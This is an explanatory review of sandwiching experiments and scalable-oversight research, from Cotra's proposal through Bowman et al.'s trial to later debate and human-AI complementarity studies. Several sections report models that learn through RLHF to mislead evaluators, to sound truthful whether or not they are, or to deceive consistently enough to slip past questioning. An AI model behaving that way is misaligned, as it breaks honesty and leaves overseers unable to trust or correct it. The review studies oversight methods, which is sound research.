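# Sandwiching experiments: what they show about supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors

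## The problem and Cotra's proposed experiment

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The supervisors are non-experts, who lack some knowledge or skill that the task needs. The model has more of it than they do, and experts have more still, so the model's ability is sandwiched between that of the two groups. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, proposed the design in a March 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a first, relaxed version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

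The experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, which means supervising a model reliably even where it is more capable than its supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues later used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A developer can fix a shortage of raters by hiring more, but that does not help if none of them can tell whether the answer is right.

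### Why human feedback weakens

Developers train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training then shifts the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process measures the raters' approval, which tracks correctness only as far as they can tell good work from bad. If they approve nine in ten correct answers and also nine in ten wrong answers that read well, their approval doesn't help distinguish the two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a model that has learned to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

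Training a model can also make raters worse at judging its outputs. In the programming experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged 31.3% of the model's outputs before RLHF and 45.7% after. On question answering, they more often marked wrong answers as right with complete confidence after RLHF. A model optimised for the real goal of the task misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

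Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that human feedback must stay accurate as models reach and pass expert level if developers are to keep using it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models rival the best humans where a program can check the answer, but lag in areas such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments. In those areas, developers still rely heavily on labels from human experts, which are expensive, or on ratings from other models, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

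Scalable oversight techniques are hard to test in advance. Researchers don't need them for tasks where they can check the model's answers themselves, and Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022 that the techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome with the systems available then. On a task that nobody can check, researchers can apply a technique but cannot find out whether it worked. If they wait for models that broadly exceed human ability, they will make their first mistakes on the systems where mistakes would do the most harm.

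### Narrowly superhuman models

Cotra's way around this relies on differences in ability between people. A model poses the problem if it surpasses the people who supervise it, even if it doesn't surpass everybody. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it is, or has the potential to be, better at a particular task than a large group of people, such as the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

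Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3's training text included so much about symptoms and remedies that Cotra thought it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so it might well respond to a question about an illness with whatever a random internet user would have written next. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it was able to give, and how they would know that they had.

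Health advice is a "fuzzy task" in Cotra's sense, one for which no simple automatic measure of success exists. Cotra set Go aside because a computer can score a finished game without consulting anyone, and enough training on wins and losses will draw out a program's full ability, so nobody has to work out how to supervise it. She excluded it even though AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, which makes it superhuman in a much stronger sense than GPT-3. She thought driving was mostly not a fuzzy task either, because simple signals such as the distance to other cars provide much of what is needed to train a self-driving car.

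Summarising text came closer. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used human ratings to train a model that wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the posters had. But the raters could still mostly tell a good summary from a bad one, so the model's work was not yet beyond their ability to judge. Cotra wanted a project that went a step further.

### The design, worked through on translation

Her formula has two steps. Researchers choose a fuzzy task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. (Irving and Askell had prefigured the idea in 2019, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).)

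Cotra sketched three versions of the experiment, covering coding, question answering, and translation between English and French. In the coding version, expert software engineers provide demonstrations and feedback to fine-tune a model (train it further) until it writes short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to reach the same performance by some process of their own. In the question-answering version, specialists in a field such as economics or physics set the standard, and people who know very little about the field try to match it.

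For example, the experiment could start with a language model that has learned a lot of English and French but has not been trained to translate reliably. People fluent in both languages write sample translations and rate the model's attempts. The researchers train the model on this material to produce a reference model, which shows what the underlying model can do under good supervision. They then set aside the reference model and everything the bilinguals wrote, and return to an untouched copy of the original model. English speakers who know almost no French supervise this copy.

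Suppose this copy translates *L'employé a été remercié en mars* as "The employee was thanked in March." The English is flawless, so a reader who doesn't know French would see nothing wrong. But *remercier* is also a polite word for dismissing someone, and in a company report the sentence may well mean that the employee was fired. English speakers who simply rated the translations would reward either one, so they need a procedure that reveals the other meaning. They might have the model list every sense of the verb, or translate the whole page and check whether the employee is still at work in April, or ask a second copy to criticize the first one's translation. They then use the resulting judgments to train the model until they are convinced that it translates well.

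The bilinguals return only at this point, to grade the new model's translations against the reference model's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design and measures the oversight method by the gap between the two models. Suppose the bilinguals accept 90% of the reference model's translations, 70% of those from a model trained on the English speakers' unaided ratings, and 85% of those from a model trained with the new procedure. The procedure has then closed 15 of the 20 percentage points between the unaided result and the reference model, where a full success would close all 20.

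According to Bowman and colleagues, non-experts must perform the task reliably and build justified confidence that they are doing so. Stopping at 70% is a more dangerous failure if the English speakers believe they have reached 90% than if they know they have not.

### Keeping the experts out

The experiment shows little if expert knowledge leaks into the second round of training, because the non-experts stand in for people supervising a model that surpasses every human, who will have no expert to ask. A reader commenting on Cotra's post wrote that the experts and their data must be completely absent from the training process, and predicted that many people would miss this requirement. Cotra agreed and replied that she should have emphasised it more.

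How far the ban should reach is less clear. Bowman and colleagues extend it to written material that experts produced beforehand, so the non-clinicians in their medical example may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. Taken strictly, that rule would also forbid the French dictionary that Cotra was willing to allow her translators. A dictionary that lists both senses of *remercier* gives the translators much of the help that bilinguals would, so a success with it would be weaker evidence.

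Researchers can also leak their own knowledge of the subject into the procedure. Cotra asked that it not rely on this knowledge in ways that wouldn't generalise to other subjects. A French-speaking researcher who tells the supervisors to ask about workplace euphemisms would break this rule, probably without noticing.

Expert knowledge also enters the experiment through the grades. Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which the non-experts work on the model until they are satisfied, and an outer loop, in which experts grade the result and the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. Each revision draws on what the experts found, so the aim is a method with which the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, before any grading, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

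The reader who stated the condition also put an 80% probability on the prediction that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would meet it in a way that generalises across subjects. A similar problem persists in business. A company owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business, will usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. People have had centuries and plenty of money to spend on that problem. Cotra granted that the reader might be right about the difficulty, but she thought that attempts at sandwiching could produce some of the conceptual progress needed.

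### What a project needs

Few tasks meet all four requirements for starting a sandwiching project: a trustworthy way to grade the outcome, a model that can do better than its supervisors, room for improvement over ordinary methods, and a plausible plan for achieving that improvement.

One possible experiment uses questions about a long document, where the model reads the whole text and each supervisor sees only a short snippet. Grading is easy because other people can read the entire document and mark the answers. The model's advantage is also easy to arrange, but it comes from hiding pages from competent readers. That only roughly imitates supervising a future model, which might have concepts that people lack altogether. Supervisors who know no medicine or law would be a closer match, if there is a model good enough at those subjects.

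It is harder to ensure that the model has room for improvement. If it already answers well after ordinary training, a new oversight method cannot help. If it answers badly, the researchers have to show that poor supervision is the cause, because a model that lacks the ability will not improve under any supervisor. The clearest sign of a supervision problem would be that larger models do no better on the task than small ones. This is probably not true of the document task, since a larger model would most likely answer more of the questions correctly. Still, a natural approach to the task would be to train one model to pick out the passage that best supports an answer, and another to choose the answer with the best support.

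### Help for the non-experts

Cotra expected non-experts to need some combination of four kinds of help:

- models that improve their judgment, for instance by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers;
- a way of breaking the problem down and splitting it among many people;
- explanations from the model of why it does what it does, in simpler terms that connect to things its supervisors understand;
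- training for the supervisors, and some means of separating their good judgments from noise and mistakes.

Debate is one way to obtain such explanations. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models, or two copies of one model, argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

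Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opposing argument. Michael and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of what human feedback might produce. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, so the judge's position is close to that of anyone deciding whether to accept what a chatbot has told them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for consultancy in general.

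### Why Cotra expected the work to be useful

Cotra's broad argument was that, just as engineers learn by building prototypes, people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves should practice on the closest equivalent available. Serious problems would then be more likely to appear in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while researchers still had time to study them.

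She also expected the experiments to show which people make good judges, how to train them, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. She conceded that most of this know-how would develop eventually anyway, but thought the experiments would produce it sooner and in better shape. Companies had little commercial reason to run sandwiching experiments in particular, since the design excludes the best supervisors. It is hard to establish how much of the know-how has reached practice. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

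Another expected benefit was better assistants. If developers learn to draw out a model's full ability on fuzzy tasks at each stage, people will have more trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research help when much more powerful systems arrive. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use the same techniques to build capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor.

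Finally, Cotra thought the experiments might produce a lasting solution, or confirm or refute parts of the schemes that theorists had proposed. She was not sure that any single method could work at every level of capability, but her starting assumption was that techniques that succeed in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of still working once a model surpasses the best human experts.

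## The first experiment and a reanalysis of its data

In their November 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues used a deliberately simple oversight method, in which non-experts chatted with a model and then answered a question themselves. They mainly wanted to find out whether researchers could run such experiments with existing models.

### Set-up

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained through RLHF to be helpful. Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks, and Bowman and colleagues analysed the results from four of the five on each task. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, whether or not their answers were right.

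One task used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it from practice exams and other free sources (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The other task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each question, which was usually too little time to read the whole text.

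They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could not search the web, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

On MMLU the chat window started empty, so participants decided what to tell the assistant, while on QuALITY it already contained the passage. A reset button cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on the participant's screen. The QuALITY instructions recommended using the button because the assistant tended not to contradict itself and often made later replies fit an earlier mistake. They also warned that anyone who simply asked the assistant for the answers would get less than three-quarters of them right.

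### How participants used the assistant

One MMLU question asked for the legal name of the condition a farmer set when selling land, that any later subdivision be restricted to single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The assistant first answered "restrictive covenant", which was not among the options. The participant started a new conversation, asked what several of the options meant, and then asked which of them fitted the case. The assistant chose "negative covenant". In another new conversation, the participant entered the whole question with all four options, got the same answer, which was correct, and submitted it.

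Other participants reported similar methods. They asked for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole, which one of them said helped avoid being primed with false answers. They turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each, to check whether the assistant was consistent. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. It accepted corrections readily, which helped when participants were right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

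Participants working on QuALITY questions could check the assistant's answers against the passage. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the passage for that quotation, or they searched for a distinctive word from its reply. This worked better for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation, such as those about a story's message.

### Scores

Bowman and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

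| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with assistant, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with assistant, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

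In the best prompting method, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and the reward model picked the version to use. The pooled vote is the four participants' majority vote, weighted by their confidence.

On both tasks, the average participant with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant did under its best prompting method. This is complementarity, since the pair did better than either could alone. On MMLU, however, the assistant had little advantage over the people supervising it. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average unassisted participant, and its best score was no higher than the unassisted participants' pooled vote. The assistant and the participants must have been getting different questions right, or combining them would have helped little.

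The expert scores are rougher than the others. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for MMLU using the scores of 95th-percentile test-takers where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. The "experts" for QuALITY are ordinary readers who had no time limit and so could finish the text.

### Confident errors

Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. They had been slightly underconfident and became somewhat overconfident.

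The pooled vote had a more serious problem with overconfidence. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY it was that confident on 89 questions and right on 88% of them. So about 16 of its 22 errors on MMLU, and about 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, were made at 99% confidence. This is probably partly because the vote multiplies the participants' probabilities as though they had judged independently, when all four had consulted the same assistant.

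Careful questioning did not always prevent these errors. One question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. A participant used the true-or-false method, with a new conversation each time, and the assistant first rejected laissez-faire leadership and then authoritarian leadership. In these replies it also said that the democratic group had been the most productive, and the participant chose that answer. The one warning sign was that the assistant's last reply ranked a "participative" style above the democratic one, but someone who doesn't know the experiment could easily take the two words to mean the same thing.

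### Departures from the full design

Bowman and colleagues skipped the step of training a model on the non-experts' judgments. Instead, they graded the participants' answers directly against the tests' answer keys. Using answer keys is much cheaper than hiring experts, but the keys contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have errors, such as a wrong official answer or an unclear question.

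Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons why their results did not show that chatting with a model would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems:

- The experiment used clear multiple-choice questions and left out the retraining step.
- Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Real overseers would have to work out for themselves when their method had become reliable. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions.
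- Chatting brings out only what the assistant will say when someone asks. It may have known more, which other incentives or an examination of its internal workings could have revealed.
- The analysis left out the highest scorer on each task. Without help, these two people got 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, better than the model's best results, so they were hardly non-experts. But removing them made it harder to notice cases where the assistant was no help. Keeping them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.
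- Participants sometimes accepted confident false claims, which makes the method unsuitable where mistakes are costly.
- Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had already had some training on this kind of task. Oversight will matter most on tasks that differ more from a model's training.

They concluded only that researchers could usefully study oversight with existing models, and that those models could help people with difficult questions.

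### Shorter conversations, better answers

Participants who outscored the assistant may have caught its mistakes by questioning it, or they may have already known the answers to some questions it got wrong. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* looks for evidence in the length of the conversations, counting only the messages participants sent.

On MMLU, correct answers followed shorter conversations, averaging 4.52 messages against 5.60 for wrong answers. The gap was larger in a replication dataset that Bowman and colleagues supplied, at 3.61 against 5.80. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. Participants who reset the conversation also did worse than those who didn't. QuALITY did not show this pattern. The averages were 4.53 and 4.54 messages in the original data, and the small difference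 in the replication could be due to chance.

The statistical tests treat the 399 original MMLU conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. The original result (p = 0.013) is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the replication provides stronger evidence in the same direction.

*Confirmation bias* suggests that some of the gain on MMLU may have come from a simple strategy in which people answered the questions they could and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This would let them score higher than either the assistant alone or they themselves did unaided, without judging whether the assistant was right.

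However, harder questions could produce the same pattern. People ask more when a question is difficult, and they are also more likely to get it wrong. Longer conversations would then be associated with errors even if every message helped, so the pattern alone is not a reason to keep conversations short.

The message counts fit both explanations. Someone who defers to the assistant on unfamiliar questions will have short conversations, or none, about the questions they know. So will someone who cross-examines it skilfully, because they don't need to when they know the answer. The absence of this pattern on QuALITY doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because the five-minute limit left little time for longer conversations about hard questions.

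The number of messages is also some evidence that participants did more than simply defer to the assistant. Someone who only deferred would send no messages when they knew the answer and one when they didn't, but correct answers followed four or five messages on average. Participants were using the extra messages for something, even if they accepted the assistant's answer in the end.

A better test would compare participants who answered the same question. All four answered every question, so the data should allow this. The comparison would control for difficulty shared by all participants, but not for differences in what each person knew. To account for those differences, researchers could limit the number of messages at random and see whether accuracy fell.

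### How much deference could explain

A simplified calculation shows how large a gain deference could produce. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers, recognises which ones they know, and accepts the model's answer to every other question. If the model's accuracy is *m*, the two together score *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which is *k*(1 − *m*) more than the model alone.

Without help, this person would guess on the questions they didn't know and get a quarter of them right. An unaided score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 0.43. Out of 100 questions, they know 43 and guess 14 of the other 57 correctly. If they instead defer on those 57 to an assistant that is right 57.2% of the time, they get about 33 of them right. Their total is then about 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman's participants averaged.

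The match is this close partly by luck. With only 100 questions, a different selection could easily have moved the observed score by a few points. The formula's result also depends on which of the assistant's scores is used. The 57.2% comes from asking the assistant for an answer straight away, whereas participants often had it explain its reasoning. With the 65.6% it reached under the best prompting method, the formula gives about 80%, more than the participants achieved.

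The gain also depends on how much the supervisors already know. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, which would put *k* at about 0.13. If these workers deferred to the same assistant on the questions they didn't know, they would score about 63%, which is lower than the assistant's own best score.

On QuALITY, the formula gives 72% or 77%, depending on which of the assistant's scores it uses, and the observed figure was 76.8%. But *k* has no clear meaning there, because participants had to find the answers in the text. *Confirmation bias* acknowledges that deference does not explain the QuALITY result, and suggests that people may have contributed different skills on that task. QuALITY participants could check the assistant by searching the passage for a quotation, while MMLU participants had no comparable check.

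### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question will score about 50% without knowing any of the answers. The formula would credit them with knowing a third of the answers, though they have none that they can safely keep.

It also assumes that people recognise perfectly what they know. Bowman's participants were fairly well calibrated on MMLU without help, but being well calibrated is a much weaker condition than recognising perfectly what one knows. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence and similar signals could show when to use a human answer and when to use a model's. Three people answered each of 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings, even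 the best selection rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the human group and the model.

The model's help may also lead people to abandon correct answers. On the questions that one model got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw a list of the model's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. They caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the drop.

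Finally, the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions a person doesn't know as on the ones they do, but people and models tend to find the same questions hard. In the data of Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 22%, given accuracies of 62.5% for the groups and 65.3% for the model.

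Deference explains less of the MMLU result if the assistant and the participant tend to miss the same questions. Suppose the assistant got 80% of the questions that a participant knew right. To average 57.2% overall, it would have to get only 40% of the others right, and deference would then bring the pair's score to about 66%. Something else, such as better prompting or success in catching errors, would have to account for the remaining nine or ten points. Deference could therefore explain the whole gain under generous assumptions and perhaps half of it under less generous ones.

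### With a stronger model

The gain from deference shrinks as the model improves, because a person's knowledge helps only where the model is wrong. If *k* stays at 0.43 and the model is right 95% of the time, the gain falls from 18 points to about 2. That is less than the share of MMLU questions that contain errors, so the gain would be hard to measure.

Even this small gain requires people to be more reliable than the model on the answers they keep. Suppose they feel sure of 43% of the answers but are wrong about one in ten of these. Overruling the model on these questions still raises accuracy by about 14 points if the model is right 57.2% of the time, but lowers it by about 2 points if the model is right 95% of the time. *ChatBench* (2025), which compared people, models and the two together on benchmark questions, found cases where people using a model did better than people alone but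 significantly worse than the model alone.

Models have already reached this range on MMLU. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90%, and the developers of some newer ones no longer report a score. Since human experts are estimated to score roughly 90%, these models no longer fall between non-experts and experts on the test as a whole.

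A clearer test of oversight would use questions about which the non-experts know almost nothing. When *k* is near zero, non-experts who defer to the model get the model's score, so they can beat it only by distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones or by getting it to give better answers. The new studies in *Confirmation bias* use questions chosen for this reason.

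## Later trials with human overseers

In later trials, researchers tested people who knew little about the subject, or models that were right more often than their supervisors. The accuracy of a person and a model working together is the model's own accuracy, plus the share of questions on which the person corrects it, minus the share on which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A person who corrects many errors therefore still makes the result worse if they spoil even more right answers.

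### Free conversation

In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. (The introduction to the study names GPT-4, but the methods section and an appendix describe GPT-3.5.) The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly beforehand. The instructions taught participants the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

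Participants' accuracy rose substantially, from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time, and the shortfall was statistically significant. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. To average 71% overall, they must also have got about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right wrong. Their score of 55% on two-option questions suggests that they knew about a tenth of the answers. If they had kept those answers and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored about 78%.

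Some of the 72 successes were luck. In 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, or worked out the answer from what it told them under questioning. So cross-examination worked on about a fifth of the model's errors, largely because GPT-3.5 was inconsistent. *Confirmation bias* warns that a competent deceiver, or a model with false but consistent beliefs, would not contradict itself.

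Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Across all questions, they moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for people who saw no arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit on questions the model got wrong also comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

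### Research that confirms the model's answer

Participants in Study 1 spent a median of seven minutes on each question, which may have been too little, and had nothing to check the model against. Study 2 gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 two-option questions on the web, over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. Its accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

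The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73%, compared with 74% for people without them. The experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would be useful to a non-expert, so the trial tested mediocre guidance. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the 39 in the second wave, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion.

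Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* attributes this to the bias in its title, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One Lojban question shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the word for crying. GPT-4's list sensibly suggested looking up both words, but also suggested checking whether the opening phrase really meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with that phrase, so confirming it doesn't help in choosing between them, but someone checking GPT-4's reasoning line by line could easily count it in the model's favour.

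Ten other people did the research without any help from AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw the answers, and stayed close to the 75% that anyone could get by accepting all of them. Seeing the answers may have lowered the scores of the most skilled participants and raised those of the least skilled. But the comparison group had only ten people, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

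Hiding the model's answer might not remove the bias. Someone checking whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what it will claim, and may expect the claim to be true because the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends testing oversight methods on judges who already lean towards the model's answer.

### Choosing between human and model answers

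Another approach is to have people and a model answer separately, then choose which answer to use for each question. Rishub Jain led or co-led three studies of it, so they are not fully independent of one another.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging trial. The researchers asked 475 people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker with web search also rated each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to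 89.3%. The researchers chose that cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the fact-checker alone.

Raters were 91.3% accurate when they could see the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them hardest towards a verdict made them less accurate.

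Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this approach on a wider range of questions, including graduate-level science and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. More than 420 people took part, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9%, the human majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination of the two 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could be due to chance.

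People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Switching to the human answer could help only on those, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would reach about 78% accuracy. Given their overall accuracies, people must have been wrong and the model right on about 28% of questions, so when exactly one of them was right, it was the model about three times out of four. To do better than the model alone, a rule has to identify disagreements in which the human is more likely to be right. The model's confidence was a poor guide to these, and on deception questions it was no better than chance at showing when the model was wrong. As a result, the combinations used the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

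The 8.9% is for people working without help, and good assistance could raise it by helping them catch more errors. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance on the questions the model was least confident about. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The other method split each question into subtasks and gave people the ones the model was least confident about. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

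Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks closer to real safety work. They too tested lists of candidate answers, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and subtasks, from Gemini. Groups of three scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the lists and 64.5% with the subtasks. Gemini alone scored about 63.4%, slightly below the groups it helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

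That small improvement came from agreeing with Gemini more often. Groups with subtasks were 11.5 points more accurate on questions Gemini got right, but their accuracy on questions it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a drop similar to the one with Sonnet's lists. On questions about whether a language model was lying, people picked the right answer from Sonnet's list only 11% of the time when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, even though the list was in random order. Groups caught 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents without help, but only 81.2% with the lists and 84.9% with the subtasks. If the help caused this decline, it could make an overseer whose main job is to catch dangerous errors less useful, even as overall accuracy rises.

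### Debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before giving up. Each participant then read a single three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

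Accuracy among the 92 people in this group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the right statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant that argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned it. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it. The second group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

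The debates helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The debate group started below 50%, so its members would have improved on average even by guessing again. But if they had guessed, about half of the 38 people who began with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one, and only four did. It is less clear how well people could tell right from wrong after the debates, because a final score of 57.6% among 92 people is still compatible with chance.

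The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weak. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They scored 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit transferred because this score is close to the main debate group's 57.6%, but the true difference could plausibly be more than ten points in either direction.

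Combining participants' verdicts produced larger gains. After the experiment, the researchers sorted the verdicts into groups of three and found that the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debates to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss a debate with one another made them more confident but no more accurate.

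Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right by itself, so their experiment can't show whether judges beat the model, though they probably didn't. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, got about 85% of the questions right when asked directly, so a person who had just asked it would have done far better than the average debate judge. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, but on these questions it gave judges only a small part of the models' knowledge.

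Models that served as judges gained less consistently than people. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The stronger models had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. When the researchers instructed models to start from a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

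### Drawing out what the user wants

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* brings in the expert only for grading, as Cotra's design requires, and reports an improvement of up to 54%. In nearly all of its experiments, though, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert.

The task is to write the requirements for a website. A user with no technical training typically starts with a single sentence, such as a request for a recipe-sharing site. The method breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also reply that they don't know or don't care. Later questions depend on earlier answers, and a model then writes the requirements document. Another model, standing in for the expert, checks how many of the intended requirements the document meets.

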